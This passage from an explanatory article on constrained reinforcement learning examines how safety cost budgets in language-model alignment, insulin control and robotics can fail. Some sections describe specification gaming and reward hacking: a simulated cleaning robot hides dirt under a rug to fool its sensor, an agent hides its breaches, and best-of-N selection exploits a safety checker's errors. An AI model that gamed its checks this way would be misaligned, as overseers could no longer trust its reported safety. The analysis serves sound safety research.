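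The other six versions ranged from 88% to 96%, and two of them did worse than Safe RLHF, including the version with equal weights, at 92%. On HarmBench, a set of hostile prompts not used in training, equal weights did about as well as Safe RLHF, and most versions with more weight on bad answers did somewhat better. So which answers the constraint emphasises seems to matter more than whether it covers the whole distribution.

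A constraint defined relative to a starting model is also weak if that model is unsafe. Here the starting model gave harmful answers to 45% of prompts, so a model could be safer than it at every rank and still give many harmful answers.

### Choosing among finished answers

All these methods retrain the language model. *Lagrangian reward augmentation*, or LARA, leaves it unchanged. In the simplest version, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and a program picks the one with the highest value of

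> reward − λ × cost

Suppose one answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 4, and another has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. At λ = 0 the program picks the first. At λ = 0.6 their scores are 0.6 and 2.6, so it picks the second.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, choose λ in advance from a small set of sample prompts. In their mathematical model of the selection, a higher λ never raises the average cost, so the program can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval, which takes far less computation than training. For Llama 3.2-3B, this gave a λ of 0.6. With lower values the average cost exceeded the budget, and higher values reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

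With this λ, picking the best answer worked better than any of the other methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF still gave the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, changing λ made hardly any difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness were closely correlated.

The bound still applies only to the average, and it holds only if users' prompts resemble the sample prompts. If every answer the model writes is harmful, the program can only select the least harmful one. Chittepu and colleagues also apply λ as the model writes each token, but only as a heuristic.

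### Answers about images

In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted Safe RLHF to models that answer questions about images. The ordinary multiplier, λ, could make training collapse, so they capped it. They call this cap a "budget bound", although it limits λ rather than the cost. In the run they show, λ quickly rose to the cap and stayed there until harmful answers became rarer, then oscillated and finally fell to zero.

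They report that win rates improved by 34.2% for safety and 34.3% for helpfulness. GPT-4o compared answers from before and after training, so these figures don't measure how many answers were still harmful. On the researchers' own test, one of the models, LLaVA-1.5, had a win rate of 58% for safety and 77% for helpfulness. Training the same model for safety alone gave a safety win rate of 96%.

The cost model was harder to train than the reward model. With 5,000 examples, the reward model picked the more helpful answer 82.2% of the time, while the cost model picked the more harmful one only 54.5% of the time, hardly better than guessing. With 15,000 examples, the cost model reached 79.3%. A team with little data could therefore find the constraint satisfied even though it had barely limited harmful answers.

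### What a budget of 0 means

A cost of 0 for a single answer means that annotators are equally likely to call it safe or harmful, but an average cost of 0 has no such clear meaning. The table shows three models that meet the budget exactly, assuming the cost model's probabilities are right.

| Costs of the answers | Average cost | Expected share of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 0 | 50% |
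| 80% at −5, 20% at 20 | 0 | 21% |
| 80% at 5, 20% at −20 | 0 | 79% |

A negative budget has the same problem. If every answer had a cost of −3, about 5% of them would be harmful, but an average cost of −3 allows a much higher percentage.

The unit of cost also differs between cost models. Dai and colleagues used a budget of −3, and Chittepu and colleagues gave their Safe RLHF baseline a budget of −10. Because each group trained its own cost model, those numbers alone don't show which budget is stricter. Dai and colleagues also trained a new cost model for each round of Safe RLHF and, after the first round, added a term that pulls all costs towards 0. A cost of −3 in the first round may therefore represent a different degree of safety from −3 in the third.

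Where zero falls also depends on the labelling rules. If the developers removed controversial political topics from the 14 categories, many answers would change from harmful to safe, but the budget would still be 0. A similar change for glucose would appear as a new limit in mg/dL, whereas this one would appear only in the instructions to the crowdworkers.

A developer could get a more meaningful budget by converting each cost into a safe or harmful verdict and limiting the rate of harmful verdicts, as Roy and colleagues did for game characters. People can check a limit such as "at most 1% of answers harmful" by reading a sample. A verdict provides less information for training than the cost does, but the developer could still train on the cost and use the rate to decide whether the finished model is acceptable.

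### When the score is wrong

Errors in the cost model's scores affect the multiplier just as real differences in harm would. If the cost model scores every answer 3 too high, a budget of 0 is effectively a budget of −3. If the scores are 3 too low, the constraint can appear satisfied while the true average is over budget by as much as 3.

Errors on particular topics are harder to notice. Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to alarming words. For example, it rated the answer "No—social engineering is dangerous and unethical; do not attempt it" as harmful. Training on such a score would teach a chatbot to avoid the subject, or at least those words. In a test on 1,000 labelled answers, they report that the cost model flagged all 534 harmful answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones.

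That is an accuracy of 58%, while Dai and colleagues reported between 84% and 96% for safe/harmful verdicts. The 58% is hard to reconcile with other results. When Peng and colleagues scored Alpaca-7B's answers with a published Safe RLHF cost model, 44% came out as safe, close to the 47% that crowdworkers had judged safe on other prompts. If the cost model flagged nine safe answers in ten, only about 5% would have come out as safe. A different version of the cost model or a different cut-off may explain the discrepancy.

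Pandit and colleagues blame the rankings for giving safe answers positive costs. When two safe answers are compared, one must be ranked as more harmful, and training raises its cost. In their worked example, with five answers per prompt, this raises a safe answer's cost above zero. But the example assumes twice as many comparisons as labels, whereas in the formula that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison comes with the labels of both answers. With equal numbers of comparisons and labels, the cost in the example is −0.45, which is correctly negative for a safe answer. The example therefore doesn't prove that rankings make the costs of safe answers positive, although they do push those costs towards zero.

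The evidence on whether to drop the rankings is mixed. When Dai and colleagues used the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, it reduced harm much less than their combined model did. Pandit and colleagues got their best results with a classifier, but they had built its training data around safe answers that contain alarming words, so the choice of examples may matter more than the formula.

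### Refusals

A harmlessness cost usually can't penalize a needless refusal. If someone asks how to kill weeds and the chatbot declines to discuss killing, the refusal poses no risk in any of the 14 categories, so only the reward model penalizes it.

An average constraint makes this worse because a very safe refusal can have a strongly negative cost, which can offset the cost of a harmful answer elsewhere. A model could then refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones while still exactly meeting the limit. Peng and colleagues include this combination of overly restrictive and unsafe answers in their description of safety compensation. With the rectified cost, an answer gets no credit for being safer than the border, so refusing a harmless question no longer offsets a harmful answer.

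Ji and colleagues instead used the labels to discourage plain refusals. On their seven-point scale, from −3 for severe harm to 3, a bare refusal gets 0 or 1, while a refusal that explains the danger and gives advice gets 2 or 3. This should lead to better refusals of dangerous requests, but it does little to help the gardener, who would get a longer refusal explaining the dangers of killing.

The labelling rule can also cause refusals directly. Pandit and colleagues label an answer as harmful if it contains information that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's apparent purpose. An answer about lethal doses would therefore be labelled harmful whether the user seemed to be a nurse or a poisoner.

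A separate constraint would address needless refusals more directly. The developer could collect harmless questions that contain alarming words, count each refusal as a cost of 1, and set a budget of, for example, 2%. XSTest, a public benchmark, already has 250 such questions, along with 200 dangerous ones. Meeting one budget would make the other harder to meet, and there might be no model that meets both. The developer would at least discover the conflict, whereas with a single harmlessness budget the extra refusals would look like success.

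## Whether a constraint met in training holds in use

When a training log shows a cost below the budget, an engineer might conclude any of these:

- The cost measured in training was within budget.
- The policy's true average cost under training conditions is within budget.
- Its true average cost will stay within budget after deployment.

Each conclusion can be wrong even when the one above it is right. A small sample can miss high-cost episodes, so the measured cost is lower than the true cost. A policy whose true cost is within budget for one simulated patient may exceed the budget for another who is more sensitive to insulin. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and flying robots, notes that standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee safety during training or after deployment.

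### How many clean episodes are enough

Suppose a policy has a cost of 500 in one episode out of ten and no cost in the others. Its true average is 50, twice the usual Safety Gym budget. In a batch of 20 episodes, the measured average is within budget if at most one episode is bad, and the chance of that is

> 0.9²⁰ + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.39

So about two batches in five make the policy look compliant.

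More episodes reduce this error. If a policy violates a limit in a share p of episodes, the chance of n episodes in a row without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below p, an engineer needs roughly 3/p episodes in a row without a violation, which brings that chance down to 5%.

| Violation rate to rule out | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
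| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If an episode is one day of glucose control, a simulator can produce 299 episodes quickly, but a real patient needs ten months. A single violation during the test raises the number of episodes needed from 299 to 473. Ruling out a violation rate of 0.1% would take one patient more than eight years.

The calculation also assumes that the engineer chose the policy before the test. Suppose training produces 20 versions of a policy that each violate the limit in 5% of episodes, and the engineer tests every version for 59 episodes. Any one version has a 5% chance of finishing without a violation, but the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. An engineer who picks a version because it had no violations has to test it again on new episodes.

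### Training with a margin, then testing on fresh data

Seldonian algorithms end with a test on fresh data. The designer states a constraint and a tolerable probability of error, δ, and the algorithm returns a solution only if the test provides enough evidence that it meets the constraint. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that such an algorithm can certify its own solution but can't regulate a policy that somebody else has trained. The buyer of a finished policy could still run the test, but only to accept or reject the policy as it is.

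Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the idea to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, uses a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, as Safe RLHF does. It then works as follows:

1. The program sets aside some of the prompts for the final test.
2. It trains the language model against a tightened constraint, average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ d, where d is the budget.
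3. The trained model answers the test prompts, and the cost model scores the answers.
4. The program calculates an upper bound on the true average cost. It returns the model if the bound is within budget, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found".

The upper bound comes from Student's t-test:

> upper bound = average + t × s / √m

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores and m is the number of answers. For δ = 0.1 and a large test, t is about 1.28. If s is 10, a test with 4,000 prompts adds 0.2 to the average, so a budget of 0 requires a measured average of −0.2 or less. With 100 prompts, the average must be −1.3 or less.

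Training aims for a much lower cost than that, which makes the model likely to pass the final test. The factor K depends on the sizes of the training batches and the final test, and Chittepu and colleagues enlarge it because training checks the cost repeatedly on the same prompts. With batches of 64 and the same standard deviation, their formula gives a K of about 0.69, so training would aim for an average cost of −6.9.

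The guarantee is

> P(the algorithm returns a model whose true average cost exceeds d) ≤ δ

"No Solution Found" counts as safe here, so an algorithm that never returned a model would satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't mean that 90% of returned models are safe. If training only produced models slightly over budget, up to one run in ten would pass the test by chance, and every returned model would be over budget.

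The proof assumes that the average of the test scores follows a bell curve, which is reasonable for large samples but not when harm is rare and severe. The policy with a cost of 500 in one episode out of ten has no bad episodes in about 12% of 20-episode tests. The average and standard deviation are then both 0, so the upper bound is also 0 and the policy passes, although at δ = 0.05 it should pass at most 5% of the time. Chittepu and colleagues mention *Hoeffding's inequality* as an alternative. It requires known minimum and maximum costs instead of a bell curve, but it needs far more data. For costs between 0 and 1,000, a margin of 5 at 95% confidence takes about 60,000 episodes. The t-test would need about 1,300 if the standard deviation were 109.

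The main experiment on the guarantee used 30 runs of HC-RLHF on a small Qwen model, with a budget of 0 and δ = 0.1. None of the resulting models was over budget on a large separate dataset. By the calculation above, 30 runs without a failure support a failure rate below about 9.5%, just within the promised 10%. But every candidate passed HC-RLHF's final test, so the experiment didn't show whether that test would reject a bad model.

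They also tried five budgets from 0 down to −12 on a Llama model, training once for each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's answers for helpfulness in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 30%. For harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF's in 46% and Safe RLHF's in 29%. Some of the gain in harmlessness may come from training against a stricter constraint, which Safe RLHF could also do with a lower budget.

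A more basic weakness is that the guarantee applies to the cost model's scores rather than to harm itself. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on rankings alone, without the safe/harmful labels that fix the position of zero in Safe RLHF. The guarantee is statistically sound on whatever scale training produced, but no one has established that zero on that scale separates safe answers from harmful ones.

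The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection, and that harmful prompts which were rare in training may become common.

### When the cost model has never seen the harm

Collecting more episodes doesn't help if the program predicts their cost wrongly. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) trained teams of agents mostly inside a world model that predicts costs as well as rewards. They compared the predicted cost over 14 steps with the real cost in 18 training runs, and the prediction was too low in 17. It was about a third too low in a StarCraft battle and in a task where two agents control a running robot. If the same shortfall applied to whole episodes, a policy with a predicted cost of 25 would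 have a real cost of about 38.

One remedy would be to keep the predicted cost well below the budget. Shmueli and Shperberg derive a sufficient margin from the model's average errors in predicting costs and in predicting what happens next. But they had no useful estimate of the second error, and if it exceeds 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, the margin is larger than the largest possible gap between predicted and actual cost.

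So they adjust λ using the cost of real episodes instead. In the StarCraft battle, with a budget of zero, λ reached 0.54 this way, compared with 0.22 when they used predicted costs. The average cost, roughly the number of units lost out of eight, was 2.05 instead of 2.49. Both averages exceeded the budget, and the difference between them was about as large as the variation between runs.

Measured costs can't correct every error in the model, as they show with a small counterexample. An agent has one decision to make and a budget of 0. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The cost model's training data contained no example of the harm, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The agent picks the action with the higher value of reward − λ × cost:

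| λ | Safe action | Unsafe action, true cost | Unsafe action, predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | −99 | 1 |

With the predicted cost, the agent chooses the unsafe action at every λ, whereas with the true cost it would switch to the safe action once λ passed 1. Because the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action, the true cost stays at 1, and λ rises by the same amount at each update without end.

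In a training log, this would look like a budget that no policy can meet, even though a safe action is available. Comparing predicted and measured costs on the same steps would reveal the difference. In practice, the real episodes would usually join the training data, and the cost model would eventually learn from them. The danger is greater when a harm is so rare that it is also missing from the measured episodes, because λ then doesn't rise and the log shows no sign of the problem. HC-RLHF's final test would also miss a harm that its cost model can't recognise, because the same model scores the test answers.

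### Eight algorithms on new patients

Even with a correct cost and a large sample, the results apply only to the conditions in which the engineer measured them. Kwon and colleagues used their diabetes simulator to test what happens when the patient changes. The simulator covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump and type 2 with and without one, and it has ten virtual patients in each age group (children, adolescents and adults).

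They trained eight constrained algorithms on one patient from each of the nine combinations of diabetes type and age group. They then tested each policy, without retraining, on the other nine patients in its group, for seven simulated days at a time instead of one. The patients differ in insulin sensitivity, absorption and other traits that the agent can't observe. The table shows time in range and a clinical risk index (lower is better).

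| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk, training patient | Risk, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO with multiplier | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
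| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

PCPO never learned the task. Kwon and colleagues judge the other seven algorithms by whether time in range is above 80% and risk is below 5. All seven met both standards on the training patients but neither on the new ones.

These are clinical measures, so the table doesn't show whether any policy exceeded its cost budget of 100. Some of the decline may also be because the new patients are harder to treat, not just unfamiliar. Training a separate policy on each new patient would help distinguish these explanations. Kwon and colleagues trained on one patient at a time because data on individual patients are scarce in practice. Training on several would probably narrow the gap.

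### A shield with safety margins

Their remedy is a shield. At each step, it pairs each of the insulin doses the policy ranks highest with every available meal size, and a prediction model forecasts the patient's glucose for each pair. The model blends several learned glucose curves to fit the patient's recent readings, so it can adapt to a new patient without retraining.

The shield penalises an action if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL at any point, although the limit is 70. The extra 10 allows for forecasting errors. If the lowest forecast value is 81 and the forecast is at most 10 too high, the true value will be at least 71. More generally, Kwon and colleagues prove that if the probability of the model overestimating glucose by more than the margin is at most α, any action the shield permits keeps glucose at 70 or above with probability at least 1 − α. For high glucose, the shield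 uses a similar margin below 180.

The predictor's typical error was 4.4 mg/dL in their main test, and they set the margin at about twice that. On unseen patients, the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1, and it exceeded the margin in five of the nine groups. The theorem still holds for those groups, but α could be so large that the guarantee is of little use.

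The shield also leaves the actions it penalises possible. It subtracts a penalty of 5, 10 or 15, chosen separately for each algorithm, from the logarithm of their probability, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. If the policy gives a dangerous dose a probability of 90% and a safe one 10%, a penalty of 5 still leaves the dangerous dose at nearly 6%, while a penalty of 10 reduces it to 0.04%.

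When glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, a separate rule makes the shield push the policy towards emergency carbohydrates and away from insulin, whatever the forecast. The rule starts at 60 to leave a margin above the severe-low threshold of 54.

Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, the shield stops using forecasts. Kwon and colleagues found that slight noise in this zone made it overreact, for example by repeatedly recommending emergency carbohydrates, so they let the policy choose the action. The forecast check would be of little use there anyway, because each forecast starts from the present reading. At 78 mg/dL, every action would fail a test that requires glucose to stay above 80. The patient still has some protection, because the simulator blocks insulin when glucose is below 70. But the forecast guarantee does not apply in this zone, which includes the last 10 mg/dL before the limit.

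### What the shield achieved

The study's best-known figures are gains in time in range of 13 to 14 percentage points for two strong algorithms, PPO with a multiplier and CPO, but these apply only to type 2 diabetes with a pump. The table gives the gain for each type, with the resulting time in range in brackets.

| Diabetes type | PPO with multiplier | CPO | Average gain, all eight algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
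| Type 1, pump | +8.1 (85.6%) | +4.7 (85.5%) | +4.5 |
| Type 2, pump | +14.2 (93.0%) | +13.5 (95.1%) | +7.8 |
| Type 2, no pump | +4.5 (81.8%) | +5.2 (80.0%) | +4.4 |

The shield could do little to improve PCPO because it can only choose among the actions a policy proposes. The shield also made glucose more variable under three of the algorithms for type 2 patients without a pump. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to emergency carbohydrates, which raise glucose suddenly.

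Kwon and colleagues also tested a simpler shield, modelled on the safety features of commercial insulin pumps. It withholds insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, forces emergency carbohydrates if glucose drops below 70, and may force a correcting dose of insulin if it exceeds 250. For type 1 patients treated by CPO, the simpler shield reduced the rate of low-glucose events from 12.4% to 1.8%, while the forecasting shield reduced it only to 5.5%. But the simpler shield raised the rate of high-glucose events from 0.3% to 7.1%, while the forecasting shield lowered it to 0.2%. The researchers prefer the forecasting shield, which gave more time in range and a lower overall risk score. A doctor whose first concern is preventing lows might hesitate to use it, at least for type 1 patients.

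Test runs took 84 to 434 seconds with the forecasting shield and 2 to 11 seconds without it. This slowdown matters less for insulin, where the controller acts every five minutes, than it would for a walking robot.

In the main tests, the simulated patients followed every recommendation. When they followed only half, the shield still added 5.0 points to time in range for PPO with a multiplier, compared with 5.6 at full compliance. In these compliance tests, Kwon and colleagues tried four penalty sizes and reported the one with the best average result, so the reported gains are probably a little too high. They warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong, and that the shield still needs testing on real patients.

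Such tests would need many patients. Each policy in the study treated only nine new ones. Even if a policy had kept all nine within every limit, it could still fail up to 28% of similar patients, at 95% confidence, and testing the same nine for longer would not lower that figure.

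## Meeting a limit without serving its purpose

Suppose a glucose controller limits every patient's time below 70 mg/dL to less than 4% of the day, in real use as well as in training. Doctors set that target to protect people from low blood sugar, but a controller can meet it and still do harm. It might let patients who used to have fewer lows spend almost 4% of the day below 70, or prevent lows by keeping glucose too high. Limits on people have similar problems, with mixed results. When daycare centres in Israel fined parents for lateness, more parents came late. England's four-hour limit in emergency departments seems to have saved lives, although hospitals visibly timed their work to meet it.

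### The argument and its weak points

The worry rests on three premises:

1. People set a limit where crossing it has tended to go with harm.
2. An agent trained under a binding constraint looks for the behaviour that earns the most within the budget.
3. That behaviour may be unlike the cases from which people drew the limit.

If all three premises hold, meeting the limit is weaker evidence of safety for a trained policy than it was in the original cases. Part of this follows from the second premise alone. Many ordinary patients who meet the 4% target will spend only 1% or 2% of the day below 70, whereas a policy with a binding constraint averages 4%.

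The first premise is not true of every limit. A motor's windings overheat at high torque whatever the robot is doing, so a torque rating doesn't depend on how earlier robots behaved. Other limits include a safety margin, so small breaches do no harm. The margin protects against small errors, as it did in the insulin shield, but a sensor that the agent has learned to fool can be wrong by any amount.

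The second premise fails when the constraint doesn't bind. The walking robot Raibo had an average torque cost of 0.002 against a budget of 0.025, so training did little to push its behaviour towards the limit. But an agent that hides its breaches also has a low measured cost and a multiplier near zero, so a slack constraint is reassuring only if the cost is measured accurately. An agent can also satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a badly written reward, as Singha (2026) points out in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*.

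The third premise says only that the behaviour *may* be unlike past cases. If the easiest way to lower the cost also lowers the harm, the limit keeps working however hard the agent pushes against it. So the question for any particular limit is what the agent will do to meet it, and at least four things can go wrong:

- Harm grows smoothly across the limit, and the agent has no reason to reduce it on either side.
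- The agent uses the budget as permission to breach.
- The agent changes the measurement instead of the thing measured.
- The harm moves to something that nobody measures.

### Harm on both sides of the line

Hospitals in England are supposed to admit, transfer or discharge 95% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Written as a cost constraint, each stay longer than four hours adds 1 to the cost, and the budget is 5% of the number of patients.

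The Office for National Statistics linked the records of 6.7 million people who visited a major emergency department in 2021 and 2022 for *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025). It compared the odds of dying within 30 days of leaving across different lengths of stay, adjusting for age, health, the reason for the visit and many other factors.

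| Hours in the department | Odds of death, relative to two hours | Cost under the four-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 12 | 2.1 | 1 |

A hospital improves its score by cutting one patient's stay from 4 hours 10 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, but not by cutting another's from 12 hours to 6, although the odds of death are about a third higher at 12 hours than at 6.

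These are only associations. The statisticians had no data on crowding, and some patients stay longer because they need specialist care. *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* (Scimex) reports on another study, of more than five million patients in England, which found a higher risk of death among those who waited over five hours for admission. That would make four hours a slightly cautious limit. But this study covered only patients admitted to a ward, and it too found serious harm well past the limit, with one extra death for every 82 patients delayed by six to eight hours.

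### A budget used in full

The two dosing rules from earlier show how a budget can make a patient worse off. Suppose a patient now follows the rule that leaves glucose below 70 for 1% of the day and in range for 70%. An agent trained under the 4% budget would switch this patient to a mixture of the two rules. Time in range would rise to 76%, but time below 70 would rise from 14 to 58 minutes a day. Some patients might welcome that. But the panel meant 4% as a ceiling, and training has made it this patient's expected result. A designer could prevent this by setting each patient's budget at the panel's figure or the patient's current level, whichever is lower.

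The best-known example of people reading a rule as permission is in *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten private daycare centres in Haifa. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for being ten or more minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week. The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre per week, calculated from the published data.

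| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini favour the explanation that the fine gave parents information. The contract had not specified the consequences of coming late, so parents were wary of doing it in case they were serious. Once the centres announced a fine, parents had reason to believe that nothing worse would follow, and they still believed this after the centres removed the fine.

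The fine was also low. Parents rarely came after half past four, and a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so 10 shekels was roughly the market price for the extra half hour. The owner received the money, and the teacher who stayed late got none of it. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have stopped the lateness.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) found the same pattern in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, which followed individual families at ten centres. Lateness rose most in families that had often been late before the fine. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues got the opposite result in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* when they described a similar situation to people recruited online, who expected to be late less often if there was a fine. Records of real pick-ups are better evidence than people's predictions of their own behaviour, but a small fine at a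 few daycare centres is a narrow basis for conclusions about penalties in general.

A reinforcement learning agent cannot respond to a penalty as those parents did. Let π₀ be the best policy without a penalty and π₁ the best policy with a penalty of λ per unit of cost. Each is best at its own task, so

> J_R(π₀) ≥ J_R(π₁)
>
> J_R(π₁) − λ J_C(π₁) ≥ J_R(π₀) − λ J_C(π₀)

Adding the two lines and dividing by λ gives J_C(π₁) ≤ J_C(π₀). A penalty therefore never raises the cost of the best policy, and π₀ is again the best policy once the penalty is removed. The daycare result depended on parents losing a fear they had before the fine, and the agent in this calculation has no such fear.

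An agent's supervisors are more like the parents. A clinic that used to investigate every severe low might stop once it has a figure for how many are acceptable.

### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a cleaning robot that can get a false reading from its sensor. The robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. It can carry dirt to a bin, one piece at a time, or cover the dirt with a rug. The sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so it counts a covered cell as clean.

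Osei first trained the robot on the sensor score alone. By the end of training, it covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none, for a sensor score of 23 out of 24. Osei then trained a second robot with a cost of 1 each time it covered dirt, plus 1 if it was still carrying dirt at the end of the episode. This robot covered nothing and delivered two pieces, and its sensor score was also 23.

For every episode in this world,

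> proxy = true + cost

where *proxy* is the rise in the sensor score and *true* is the number of pieces delivered to the bin. A delivered piece adds 1 to proxy and 1 to true. A piece that the robot covers, or picks up and never delivers, adds 1 to proxy and 1 to cost. Dirt that it never touches adds nothing to either side.

If a program stops the robot from ever exceeding a cost of K, then

> true ≥ proxy − K

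With K = 1, a rise of 4 in the sensor score guarantees at least three deliveries. An ordinary budget d on average cost gives the same bound, but only for averages. The bound also doesn't make the robot work, since a robot that stands still satisfies it with zeros throughout. Osei proved the result for a hard cap but did not test one. The second robot trained with a fixed weight of 2 on cost, so it is an example of a penalty.

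The identity depends on a complete list of the robot's tricks. If the robot could also brush dirt under a sofa, the equation would need another term:

> proxy = true + cost + dirt under the sofa

With a cap of K = 0, the robot could then raise its sensor score by 4 and deliver nothing, all within the constraint.

Knowing every trick also makes the constraint almost unnecessary. Leaving aside discounting and the hints that guide exploration, the second robot's training total is

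> proxy − λ × cost = true + (1 − λ) × cost

At λ = 1 this equals the number of deliveries. Osei emphasises that the robot never receives the true reward in training, but the cost function supplies the missing information. A designer who could write that cost function could have rewarded deliveries directly.

The experiment is weaker evidence than the algebra, partly because it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The second robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and also learned from 20 recorded episodes of genuine cleaning, which the first robot didn't have. These recordings made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, new data overwrote them, and the second robot's performance fell back towards the first robot's. Osei also used only one layout. He describes the final policy as free of abandoned dirt, but its cost of 1 with no covering means that the robot ended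 the episode still holding a piece.

*IR³* (2026) is a step towards finding exploits automatically. It splits a language model's learned reward into a clean part and a part linked to exploits, then uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average of the exploit part below a ceiling. The ceiling does not limit exploits that the analysis puts in the clean part.

Singha proposes relying less on the reward when several value networks give an action different values, or when human raters disagree about it. This assumes that the networks or raters will disagree where the reward is wrong. But after thousands of covered cells, networks trained on the sensor score would probably all give rugs a high value.

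### Selecting for the safety check's mistakes

An agent can benefit from a sensor's errors without tampering with the sensor. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a system in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt. A safety model rejects some of them, and the program returns the remaining answer with the highest reward score. The authors call it *safety hacking* when the returned answer passes the safety model but is unsafe.

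Suppose the safety model rarely errs, but one answer in 100 is unsafe and passes, and the reward model happens to score such answers above all the safe ones. The program returns an unsafe answer whenever at least one appears among the N:

> P(unsafe) = 1 − 0.99^N

That chance is 1% for a single answer, 63% for 100 answers and 95% for 300, although the safety model is equally accurate throughout. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto prove a general version. If unsafe answers that pass the check are sufficiently over-represented among the highest reward scores, the chance of returning one approaches 100% as N grows, even when both models have tiny average errors.

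The test used 714 hostile prompts, with 256 answers to each from a Qwen model. Llama Guard, a published safety model, checked the answers, and a separate classifier judged which were actually unsafe. With one answer per prompt, 9.1% of the returned answers were unsafe. With the best of 256, the figure was 13.4%. With a different reward model but the same answers and safety check, it fell to 6.8%.

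At N = 256, every answer that passed the check was unsafe in only 1.6% of cases under either reward model. The rest of the difference came from how the two models ranked safe answers against unsafe ones. This narrows the third premise. Searching harder within a limit causes trouble when unsafe answers that pass the check receive higher rewards than safe ones, and it can help when they receive lower rewards.

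The rise from 9.1% to 13.4% is much smaller than the theory allows, and the second classifier may have mislabelled some of the "unsafe" answers. The system only chooses among independent answers. Training, or a search that builds on its earlier attempts, could steer towards errors that random sampling would hardly ever produce. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto think repeated steering might make the problem worse, but they did not test this.

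Their remedy limits how far the choice may depart from a random pick among the accepted answers, which caps the damage at any N. It can't remove unsafe answers that were accepted. With the better reward model, it did slightly worse than taking the top answer (8.7% unsafe versus 6.8%) because it also weakened a helpful ranking.

### Harm that moves elsewhere

In the glucose problem as first written, the constraint counts only low glucose. Above 180 mg/dL, the agent loses no more reward at 400 than at 190. Training may even favor 400, because glucose then has further to fall before it is too low.

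People with diabetes make a similar trade-off. According to *Fear of hypoglycemia*, a review, patients with a strong fear of lows tend to keep their glucose higher, which may increase the risk of long-term complications. *Fear of hypoglycemia is linked to poorer glycemic control* compares adults with type 1 diabetes with and without this fear. Long-term glucose control was poor in 23.5% of the fearful group and 8.8% of the rest, and the fearful group spent more time above 250 mg/dL. The groups did not differ significantly in lows, so the higher glucose seems to have given little protection. Poor control could also cause the fear, since people whose glucose is hard to control have more reason to fear lows.

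The simple pump-style shield that Kwon and colleagues tested is a clearer case, because the same simulated patients had far fewer lows but far more highs with the shield.

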